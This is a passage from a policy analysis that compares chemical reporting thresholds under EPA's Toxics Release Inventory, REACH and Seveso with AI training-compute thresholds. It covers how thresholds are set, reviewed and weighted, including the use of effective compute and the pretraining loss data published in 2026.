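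For the same chemicals, the agency withdrew a short form that some facilities could file instead of the full one. It also told facilities to stop rounding releases of half a pound or less to zero.

### What EPA expected the rule to cost

EPA expected 19,990 more forms a year from about 11,300 facilities, of which 3,114 would be reporting for the first time. Its final estimate of the cost to industry was $145 million in the first year and $80 million a year after that, or about $7,250 and $4,000 per form. These totals were somewhat lower than those it gave for the same thresholds when comparing options. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported in *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999) that the forms would take 2.1 million hours in the first year and 1.2 million a year after that, or roughly 105 and 60 hours per form.

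More than 5,300 of the new forms would be about mercury. If that estimate was right, the old thresholds had been producing fewer than 1% as many mercury reports as the new one would.

EHS Today's *Clinton Lowers Toxic Release Limits* (1999) reports that the National Association of Manufacturers called the approach "willy-nilly". Many commenters, including companies and trade groups, had a more substantial complaint. They wanted EPA to show that releases this small posed a measurable risk, or at least to estimate how many pounds of releases the new forms would reveal. EPA did neither. It said that Congress had left communities to judge which risks were acceptable, and that existing data could not support an estimate of releases. It added that pounds are a poor measure of a report's value, since learning about a 20,000-pound release is not exactly twice as useful as learning about a 10,000-pound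 one. That last point is fair, but EPA did not estimate the benefits either, so it is hard to say whether the information was worth $80 million a year. The evidence that the old thresholds were failing is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

### Lead and the limits of the criteria

EPA intended to reuse its two classes for other chemicals and soon applied them to lead. Its *Lead and Lead Compounds; Lowering of Reporting Thresholds* (2001) cut the threshold to 100 pounds, with the first reports due in July 2002. Lead contained in stainless steel, brass and bronze alloys was exempt from the lower threshold.

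The criteria fit lead awkwardly. A half-life describes how quickly a substance such as a pesticide breaks down, but lead is an element and can't break down, so it passes any test of persistence, as iron would. Its chemical form can change, though, and this affects how easily living things absorb it. EPA argued that acidic soil and water with little clay or organic matter can keep lead in a form that organisms take up. It also cited studies in which the bioaccumulation factor in aquatic plants and animals was often above 1,000, and in some species 5,000 or more.

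Critics object to applying such criteria to metals because many organisms regulate the amount of a metal in their bodies, so the concentration in their tissue does not rise in proportion to the concentration in the water. Suppose an animal contains 1 milligram of a metal per kilogram whether the water around it holds 1 microgram per litre or 100. The factor, which is the concentration in the animal divided by the concentration in the water, is 1,000 in the cleaner water and 10 in the dirtier water, so the metal looks more hazardous where there is less of it. EPA later accepted much of this argument, concluding in its 2007 framework for assessing metals that the science did not support using these factors as general cut-offs for a metal's hazard.

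The 100-pound threshold for lead survived, and it is easy to defend on other grounds because lead harms children at very low doses. But EPA had reached the right result using a measure designed for a different kind of substance. After the change, many smaller sources appeared on the register, but most of the lead by weight has come from metal mines, most of which handle enough lead to exceed the old thresholds anyway. People can therefore learn a lot from a lower threshold about where a chemical is, even when it adds little to the national total.

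EPA still uses the 1999 classes. In 2016 it added a flame retardant, hexabromocyclododecane, to the register with a threshold of 100 pounds, under a rule listed in EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals Rules Under the TRI Program*. In 2022 it added 12 chemicals, classed one of them as a PBT chemical and gave that one the 100-pound threshold, as EPA's *Addition of Certain Chemicals* explains.

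### PFAS

Congress itself set the threshold for PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a large family of synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly and are used in products ranging from non-stick coatings to firefighting foam. A defence law of December 2019 added a first group of them to the register with a threshold of 100 pounds, without requiring EPA to assess each one against the PBT criteria.

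The same law automatically adds further PFAS on the 1 January after certain events, such as EPA finalising a toxicity value, a figure for how harmful the chemical is at a given dose. EPA's *Implementing Statutory Addition of Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (2026) records the latest addition. The agency finished its review of a compound called PFHxS and its salts in 2025, so companies have had to track one of the salts since January 2026 and must report on it by July 2027. The addition brought the number of PFAS on the register to 206.

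Congress lowered the reporting threshold to 100 pounds but left the trace exemption in place, and few reports came in. EPA removed the exemption in 2023, starting with reports for 2024. The law also gave EPA five years to decide whether 100 pounds was the right level. According to EPA's *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI*, the agency concluded in December 2024 that it had too little data to justify a change. It expects to look again once it has five years of reports without the exemption, in 2029 at the earliest.

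EPA also suggests that if reporting stays limited, it may have to lower the threshold to capture a substantial majority of releases. That sounds closer to the reading it rejected in 1999, which counts unreported releases in the total.

A separate proposal from October 2024 would add 16 individual PFAS and 15 categories covering more than 100 others. EPA would count all members of a category together towards a single 100-pound threshold. A factory using 60 pounds each of two compounds in the same category would have to report, which it would not if each compound had its own threshold. The proposal was still pending in February 2026.

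### A lower compute threshold for biological models

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, had the only compute threshold that varied by hazard. It covered general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", meaning the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the three state laws set a lower threshold for biological models.

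The reasoning resembles EPA's on dioxins. A biological model might help somebody design a dangerous virus or toxin, but developers train such models with far less compute than a leading chatbot, so a single threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed all of them. At least two models have exceeded the lower threshold. Epoch AI estimated that training xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from 2023, took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24.

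But Evo 2 also shows that the category is rough. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants because of the risk of misuse, so a model at twenty times the threshold was trained without the data that would worry a regulator most. Somebody could train a much smaller model almost entirely on those genomes and stay below 10^23 operations.

The word "primarily" creates a gap much like the trace exemption. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses a tenth of them on biological sequences. The biological training amounts to 5 × 10^24 operations, fifty times the special threshold. Neither threshold applies, however, because the model is not trained primarily on biological sequences and its total compute is below the general threshold. A counting rule could close the gap by applying the lower threshold to the biological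 share of any model's training. Developers would then have to record how much compute they used on each type of data, which seems feasible.

Choosing the level is harder. Before EPA split its threshold, it had half-lives and bioaccumulation factors for individual chemicals, field evidence that these properties led to exposure, and a rough estimate of how many facilities would report at each level. A regulator splitting a compute threshold can make a similar estimate by counting models, but it has no equivalent of the half-life. The order defined its category by an ingredient, sequence data, rather than by a measured property, so the category was a bit like a class of all chemicals that contain chlorine, which would include both PCBs and table salt. To do better, somebody would have to train or test biological models of different sizes, on different data, to find out roughly when they begin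 to give real help with dangerous work.

Biology is probably the easiest case for a lower threshold, because biological sequence data is distinctive and a developer knows before training whether it will use any. A lower threshold for models that are good at breaking into computers would need a similar marker. Program code is the obvious candidate, but nearly every general model is trained on it.

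Lawmakers could still set a low provisional threshold for a suspect class and order a review before they have this knowledge, as Congress did with PFAS. The duty would have to be light, because many of the models covered would turn out to be harmless. It would also have to cover mixed models from the start, or reviewers could have too few reports to tell whether the threshold was right, as EPA did in December 2024.

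## Who may change a threshold, and what happened when they tried

Lawmakers who write a threshold into law also decide who may change it, what that body must show first, and whether it must review the threshold by a set date. American and European chemical law differ on all three points. EPA can change the thresholds of the Toxics Release Inventory at any time, as long as facilities still report a substantial majority of releases. The European Commission had to review the lowest band of REACH by fixed dates, but some of the most important changes to that band require new legislation.

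### The short form

Facilities report to the American register on one of two forms. The long one, Form R, gives how many pounds of a chemical the facility released into air, water and land, and how many it recycled, burned for energy or treated. The short one, Form A, names the chemical and the facility but gives no quantities.

EPA created the short form in 1994 by raising the long form's threshold for some facilities from the usual 25,000 or 10,000 pounds of a chemical handled to one million. To use the higher threshold, a facility had to have no more than 500 pounds of the chemical in its waste, counting recycling and treatment as well as releases, and certify on the short form that it qualified.

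EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) raised the short form's limit from 500 pounds to 5,000, of which no more than 2,000 could be releases. It also opened the short form to PBT chemicals other than dioxins, if a facility released none of the chemical and recycled or treated no more than 500 pounds. A factory that released 1,900 pounds of toluene and recycled 2,800 would have had to file the long form under the old limit. Under the new one, its neighbours would learn only that it had released between zero and 2,000 pounds. EPA's database would record the midpoint, 1,000 pounds, the same figure as for a factory that released 50.

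The October 2005 proposal had gone further, with no cap on releases. EPA was also considering collecting reports every other year. EPA received well over 100,000 comments, and only about 30 commenters were in favour. It then added the cap and dropped the idea of less frequent reports.

### Pounds, forms and neighbourhoods

EPA defended the change by saying it expected less than 1% of the register, measured by weight, to lose detailed reporting. When EPA (2009) later undid the rule, it estimated the affected releases at 5.7 million pounds, about 0.13% of the 4.5 billion pounds that facilities reported for 2005.

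Congress's auditors, by then called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted forms rather than weight. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) found that more than 22,000 of nearly 79,000 long forms could disappear, and that about 3,500 facilities would no longer have to report any figures. In EPA's data, 557 of the 8,961 ZIP codes with at least one long form could have lost all of them. These counts are compatible with the figures by weight because a few very large sources account for most of the weight, while most forms report small amounts.

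GAO's figure of 22,000 probably overstates how many long forms the rule itself would have removed. EPA counted 13,708, and the difference is about the number of long forms that facilities could already replace with short ones under the old limit. Facilities used the short form only 54% of the time when they could. At that rate, the public would have lost about 7,400 long forms, or 9% of the total, which is still much more than 0.13%.

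In exchange, EPA expected industry to spend 3% fewer hours on the register, saving about $6 million a year. GAO thought the estimated saving was too high because EPA had used old figures for how long the forms take, and newer figures cut the saving by a quarter. EPA also had ways to reduce the work without removing any information. It estimated that its free reporting software had reduced the work by 15%.

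EPA had a better case for the PBT half of the rule. Only facilities with zero releases qualified, so neighbours could tell from a short form that nothing had been released. Of the roughly 2,700 long forms that EPA expected to become eligible, about 2,100 also had zeros for recycling and treatment.

GAO was most critical of how EPA had reached its decision. An EPA working group had dropped the tenfold increase from its options because of the effect on the register, so nobody had analysed its costs and benefits. EPA's administrator had promised the White House budget office a reduction in paperwork by the end of 2006, and senior managers restored the option at that office's direction. The budget office disputed GAO's account of its role. The package that EPA's other offices received for their final review of the proposal did not include the option.

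The statutory test did little to stop any of this. EPA argued that a short form still counts as reporting because it gives the public a range for releases, and that more than 99% of the pounds would stay on long forms. A test of "total releases" protects the national total but has no provision for the many people who use the register to find out about a nearby plant.

### Congress takes the decision back

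According to the Center for Effective Government's *States Sue EPA for Reduced Reporting on Toxics*, twelve states led by New York sued EPA in November 2007, arguing that the higher limits violated the right-to-know act that created the register. The California Attorney General's *Brown Sues EPA For Subverting Toxic Disclosure Rules* (2007) accused the agency of letting companies hide information at thousands of facilities. After EPA rejected GAO's request for a proper study of costs and benefits, GAO suggested that Congress consider reversing the rule.

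Congress reversed the 2006 rule in March 2009, in a spending bill. Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* (2009) credits the provision to Senator Frank Lautenberg, one of the three senators who had asked for GAO's study. The provision barred EPA from spending money on the rule, declared that it had "no force or effect", and restored the old text "until any future action taken by the Administrator". This undid even the reasonable part of the rule, about PBT chemicals, but EPA kept the power to issue a new one.

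EPA restored the old limits the next month without asking for comments, because the law left it no choice. It estimated that the reversal would cost industry $7.4 million a year, or about $540 per form. Facilities that had sent in short forms after the bill became law had to check whether they still qualified, and file again if they did not. The higher limits had applied only to reports for 2006 and 2007.

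### Reviews of the 1 to 10 tonne band

EPA acted quickly and with too little analysis, while the European Commission has had the opposite problem with REACH. Article 138 of the regulation required the Commission to review the lowest tonnage band, where firms supply only basic data.

In one review, the Commission had to consider whether to extend the chemical safety report, which companies must write from 10 tonnes a year, to smaller amounts. It had to weigh the costs to manufacturers, how those costs fall along the supply chain, and the benefits for health and the environment. The deadline was June 2014 for CMR substances, which are known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and June 2019 for the rest. A second review covered whether firms in the 1 to 10 tonne band should submit more test data. After the reviews, the Commission could propose changes "if appropriate",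 but did not have to.

The Commission hired a consultancy, RPA, which produced four rounds of studies between 2012 and 2020. RPA's *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews* describes the first two. Companies did not have to register most low-tonnage substances until June 2018, so RPA had to simulate the registrations it was assessing in the early studies.

The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018), published months before the real data were due, recommended only a study of whether companies, especially small ones, could afford new requirements. It concluded that the regulation's main terms did not need to change. It also reported that the lighter requirements below 10 tonnes had encouraged firms to develop new substances, as the drafters had hoped.

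The European Commission published its review of CMR substances in October 2020, more than six years late, in *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*. By the end of 2019, companies had registered 9,520 substances in the 1 to 10 tonne band. About 6,000 had no registration in a higher band, less than a third of the 20,000 the Commission had forecast in 2001. Of the 9,520 substances, only 294 were CMR substances, and 209 of these already had a safety report because other registrations covered larger amounts.

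The Commission's main cost items add up to about €13,000 for a CMR substance registered only in the lowest band, and about €9,000 for one also registered in a higher band. The total for all 294 substances is roughly €3 million, excluding the cost of gathering information from customers and extending safety data sheets. By comparison, companies had spent between €2.3 billion and €2.6 billion on the first two REACH registration deadlines, according to the Commission.

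Savings for customers would offset some of that cost. A business that uses a CMR substance already has to assess the risks under laws on worker safety, products and waste, at a cost of €1,500 to €3,500 per use. A supplier's safety report would cover much of this assessment for all its customers. RPA's middle scenario in 2017 assumed two uses with 30 customers each, so the customers' assessments cost €150,000 per substance. The 2020 review assumed only about six customers per supplier, which lowers the figure to around €15,000 for a single use. Even then, the possible saving is about as large as the cost of the report.

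For these substances, there was also little reason to worry about small firms. Of the 929 companies affected, 82% were large and 9% were small or very small.

Companies also don't have to check whether a substance is a PBT chemical below 10 tonnes, because that check is part of the safety assessment. The Commission's consultants assumed that screening would flag 2.7% of substances, and that a fifth of those would prove to be PBT chemicals. If these rates hold for the 5,744 substances with full basic data in the lowest band only, screening would flag about 155, of which about 31 would be PBT chemicals. But most of the 5,744 are not CMR substances, and the Commission postponed its review of non-CMR substances.

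### The revision that never came

Also in October 2020, the Commission promised a full revision of REACH, but it postponed the proposal several times. On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal panel for checking the quality of impact assessments, rejected a first version. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not make the proposal. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), Roswall argued that companies needed legal certainty and that this was the wrong time to reopen the law. Germany and other member states had pressed for that outcome.

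Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision. Campaigners had complained for months about lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry and 14 with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

The Commission can still amend the annexes of REACH without a new law. Annex VII lists the tests for the lowest tonnage band, so the Commission could require more data for that band, and according to the National Law Review it still might. But an article of the regulation sets the 10-tonne threshold for the safety report, so the Commission cannot lower it by amending the annexes, even though its own figures gave fairly good support for a lower threshold for CMR substances.

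### Who can reset the compute thresholds

| Threshold | Who can change it | Test for a change | Required review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | EPA, by rule | Facilities still report a substantial majority of releases | None |
| REACH safety report, 10 tonnes | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Review must weigh costs and benefits | By 2014 for CMR substances, 2019 for others |
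| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Threshold should reflect the state of the art | No fixed date for the threshold |
| California SB 53, 10^26 operations | State legislature | None for the legislature | Yearly recommendations, from January 2027 |

The AI Act gives the Commission a power much like EPA's. Under Article 51, it can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. It should do this when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

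Under that test, the Commission could raise the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models or lower it because algorithms have improved. EPA similarly read "different" thresholds to mean higher or lower ones.

California's arrangement is closer to Article 138. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature can ignore the recommendation. The annual requirement does make a six-year delay in reporting harder.

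The July text of the FRONTIER Act would instead let federal officials make the final decision on the threshold. Two earlier American measures took the same approach. President Biden's executive order directed the Commerce Department to write and update the technical conditions, with a default of 10^26 until it did. SB 1047 would have let a California agency set the compute threshold from 2027.

### What a fixed number covers as training runs grow

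The number of models above 10^25 operations rose from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later. By April 2025 it was about 30, and two models had passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning took these counts from Epoch AI's data and forecast their growth in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The table gives their middle estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three columns of figures are running totals, and the last gives only the new models each year.

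| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast for December 2026 is about 77 models above the EU's threshold and 24 above the American one. David Sacks has said that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, which fits the forecast of up to five models above that level.

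Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, as it was divided from 2017 to 2023, and counted how many models exceeded each threshold. They repeated this 1,000 times with different assumptions, for instance about how much of a year's compute goes into the largest model.

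The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within the ranges the paper's method produced. This is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because the method was built using data from the same years. The paper's database also includes only notable AI models, so the true counts are probably somewhat higher. But the AI Act does not impose duties for every model above 10^25 FLOP, since some are never sold in the EU and others may be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

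Even with these doubts, the forecast shows that delaying a review affects a compute threshold differently from a chemical one. REACH's bands cover roughly similar sets of substances from one year to the next, so the law stayed about as demanding while the Commission delayed. A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, so a regulator that keeps postponing its review is in effect choosing a broader law. In the middle forecast, the EU's threshold picks up 32 more models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

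Kumar and Manning see two responses. Governments can hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or they can narrow the scope. Narrowing the scope could easily revive the dispute over the 2006 rule. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of all training compute. If that still holds and the largest run is around 10^27 operations, the Commission could raise its threshold to 10^26 and correctly say that it still covered about 90% of the year's training compute, even though it would have dropped 53 of the 77 models in the forecast. Lawmakers who give an agency this power should therefore specify what a new threshold has to keep covering, and in what unit. For AI, the number of developers or of models with particular dangerous abilities would be a better unit than total compute.

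A threshold could also move by itself. For example, a law could cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, which in the forecast means a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This suits a law meant to help people spot new dangers at the frontier, but not one meant to cover every dangerous model.

It would also make a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. Kumar and Manning's version partly addresses this by fixing the reference model for three months at a time. A large training run can last longer than that, so the law would need to apply whichever threshold was in force when training began. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret, so it would probably need to require developers to report runs above some fixed amount of compute.

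## Weighting quantities by potency

Regulators can also leave a threshold where it is and change how much each unit counts towards it. They do this when a law covers several substances that cause the same kind of harm at very different doses. They pick one substance as the reference, give every other substance a factor for its potency relative to that one, and apply the threshold to the weighted total:

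weighted total = (quantity 1 × factor 1) + (quantity 2 × factor 2) + …

Suppose 10 grams of substance B do as much harm as 1 gram of substance A. With A as the reference, B has a factor of 0.1, and a plant that releases 3 grams of A and 20 grams of B has a weighted total of 5 grams. AI researchers have a similar measure, effective compute, in which an operation counts for more if the developer uses better training methods.

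### Toxic equivalents for dioxins

The 17 dioxins and related compounds on the American register harm the body mainly in the same way, by binding to the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, a protein in cells. Toxicologists compare them with one of the most potent, TCDD, which escaped from a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso in 1976. A World Health Organization (WHO) panel gives each compound a toxic equivalency factor, based mostly on experiments with animals and cells.

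In the panel's 2005 list, which EPA later recommended for risk assessments, TCDD has a factor of 1. The weakest compounds, OCDD and OCDF, have factors of 0.0003, meaning they are about 3,300 times less potent than TCDD.

EPA's reporting threshold of 0.1 gram does not account for these differences. A plant that produces 0.2 grams of OCDD must report, although that amount is only as toxic as 0.06 milligrams of TCDD. A plant that produces 0.05 grams of TCDD does not have to report, although its output is more than 800 times as toxic. Real plants produce mixtures, so the difference is rarely this large, but the mix varies by industrial process.

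EPA partly fixed the problem in 2007, when it told facilities to report the grams of each compound separately so that it could calculate the toxic equivalents itself. The threshold is still based on mass alone. A decent argument for this is that a plant manager shouldn't need a breakdown of 17 compounds to find out whether the law applies.

The factors also change over time. An international scheme of 1989 gave OCDD a factor of 0.001. The WHO cut it to 0.0001 in 1998, raised it to 0.0003 in 2005, and returned it to 0.001 after another review in 2022. If the threshold had used toxic equivalents, these revisions alone could have moved a plant producing mostly OCDD in and out of the law's coverage.

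### Global warming potential

Carbon dioxide is the reference for greenhouse gases. A gas's global warming potential is the heat one tonne of it traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat one tonne of carbon dioxide traps in that period. Multiplying each gas's tonnage by its global warming potential and adding the results gives a total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The choice of period matters a great deal for methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but lasts only about 12 years in the air. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s 2021 report, methane's factor is about 81 over 20 years, 28 over 100 years and 8 over 500 years. Lawmakers cannot determine by measurement which period to use. The IPCC's 1990 report presented all three as candidates for discussion. Governments settled on 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol, while New York's 2019 climate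 law uses 20 years.

By comparison, the IPCC's 100-year factor for methane has changed only modestly. It was 21 in 1995, 23 in 2001, 25 in 2007 and 28 in 2013, and it was still about 28 in 2021.

Even a modest revision to a potency factor can move a site across a threshold. EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme set a threshold for landfills of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. EPA first counted each tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a landfill generating 950 tonnes of methane a year would have been at 19,950 tonnes. Its total would have risen to 23,750 tonnes when EPA raised the factor to 25 in 2014, and to 26,600 when EPA adopted 28 in 2025, at which point it would have had to report.

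### The Seveso sum for accident hazards

After the accident at Seveso, European governments wrote a directive on sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Each substance has a lower threshold, above which the operator must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents, and an upper one, above which it must also write a safety report and emergency plans. An operator with several substances divides each quantity by its own threshold and adds up the results:

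(quantity 1 ÷ threshold 1) + (quantity 2 ÷ threshold 2) + …

The directive applies if the sum is 1 or more. This is the same kind of weighted total as before, with 1 divided by the threshold as the factor.

The lower threshold is 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both, but 6/10 + 25/50 is 1.1, so the lower-tier duties apply. The upper thresholds are 25 and 200 tonnes, which gives a sum of 0.365, so the upper-tier duties do not apply.

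A tonne of chlorine thus counts five times as much as a tonne of ammonia in the lower tier and eight times as much in the upper one. Chlorine is equally toxic in both tiers, so these factors partly reflect lawmakers' judgements about what each tier should cover. The directive also calculates separate sums for health hazards, for fire and explosion, and for harm to the environment. A site at 0.6 of the threshold for phosgene, a poison gas, and 0.6 of the threshold for propane stays outside the directive, because the two fractions go into different sums.

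President Biden's executive order on AI could have used a sum like this to combine its general threshold (10^26 operations) with its biological one (10^23). A developer that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations on general data and 6 × 10^22 on biological sequences would have been at 0.6 of each threshold and had no duties, but the fractions would have added up to 1.2. General ability and biological training plausibly make each other more dangerous, though a regulator would want some evidence of this before adding the fractions.

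### What makes weights workable

A weighted total makes sense if the quantities in it cause harm by the same mechanism, so that one can substitute for another. Their effects also need to be roughly additive, meaning that each gram of a substance adds the same harm regardless of how much of it is present and what else is in the mixture. The weighting factors have to come from measurements that the regulated firms don't control, and an expert body has to revise the factors as those measurements improve.

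| Condition | Dioxins | Greenhouse gases | Seveso sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Same receptor | All trap heat | Only roughly, within each of three hazard groups |
| Near-additivity | Reasonable approximation | Very close for one site's emissions | Assumed |
| Independent measurement | Published toxicology | Published physics and chemistry | Thresholds written into law |
| Body that revises the factors | WHO panel | IPCC | EU lawmakers |

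The Seveso sum meets these conditions least well, but regulators still use it because without it a site could hold many different hazardous substances and escape the law as long as each was below its own threshold.

### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts for improvements in model design, training procedures and data, which let developers do more with the same computation:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

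The efficiency factor is the number of operations a reference method would need to reach the same performance, divided by the number the developer used. The reference method, usually from an earlier year, serves as the baseline, as carbon dioxide does for greenhouse gases.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025. In 2026 it uses improved methods and 3 × 10^25 operations to train a better model, which would have required 10^26 operations with the 2025 methods. The efficiency factor is therefore about 3.3, and the new model's effective compute is 10^26 in 2025 terms. The model is far below California's threshold of 10^26 operations by a plain count, but right at it when measured by effective compute.

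AI developers used effective compute in their first safety policies to decide when to test a model again. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI chose a twofold increase in its draft framework later that year, and Google DeepMind aimed for a sixfold one in 2024. If each year training compute grows fourfold and methods become about 2.8 times as efficient, these increases would take roughly seven, three and nine months, respectively.

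These policies only required a developer to compare its new model with its own previous one, so any error in the reference method largely cancelled out and nobody had to agree on how to convert one company's operations into another's. A law with a single threshold for all developers would require that conversion.

### How researchers estimate the efficiency factor

Researchers usually estimate the factor from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the loss is lower when it gives the correct one a higher probability. Developers train several models with the same method and different amounts of compute, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to estimate how much compute the method would need to match another model's loss.

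*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report by the small AI developer Magic on its own models, gives an example. One of these models, trained with around 10^23 operations, had a loss of 0.202 bits per byte of text on a collection of private code. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), reached the same loss with about 48 times as much computation. So on code, Magic's factor relative to DeepSeek's method is about 48.

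The factor changes with the test material, however.

| Compared with | Code | Research papers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 | 35 | 15 |

Nvidia trains more than eight times as efficiently as DeepSeek when measured on mathematics, but about as efficiently when measured on code. A regulator would have to choose the test material, much as governments had to choose a time horizon for measuring methane's warming effect.

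Magic's example is also a good argument for some adjustment. Its largest run used roughly ten times as much compute as the one that matched DeepSeek, but was still well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Magic says the largest run cost about $4 million, and estimates that DeepSeek's method would need more than $100 million to produce an equally good base model. At the same price per operation, DeepSeek's method would use at least 25 times as much compute, enough to cross the EU threshold.

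Estimates of how fast the factor grows differ just as much. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate the efficiency factor grows 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Compounded over three years, that range becomes 6 to almost 150. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies.

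In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out where the gains come from. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different data. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or slightly less than doubling each year.

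So an efficiency factor that counted only better algorithms, in the literal sense, would have missed most of the improvement. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity. They also think the main value of better model designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which an efficiency factor measured at one small scale doesn't capture.

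Davidson's article explains that the scale is a problem because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In another invented example, a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. The factor of 3.3 in the first example also depends on scale. If the company used its 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the result might match 2.5 × 10^25 operations with the old methods, a factor of 2.5. Both calculations are reasonable, but they give different factors for the same methods.

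### The 2026 loss data

The leading companies had given outsiders little recent evidence on any of this until November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The post reports loss as log-perplexity, another name for the same measure, and proposes it as a basis for shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

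METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the fit, and METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site.

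Training methods did not necessarily improve seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI's record doesn't separate the two causes. The curve can also understate improvement. If a developer uses a more efficient method to reach the same loss with less compute, the curve stays flat while the efficiency factor rises.

The break could have happened without a sudden jump in the pace of research. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied a backlog of ideas and unused computing capacity over a few months. Anthropic's data give this some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems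 to have fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the curve might not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into pieces, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real, and a change made in 2024 would not easily explain a break in 2026.

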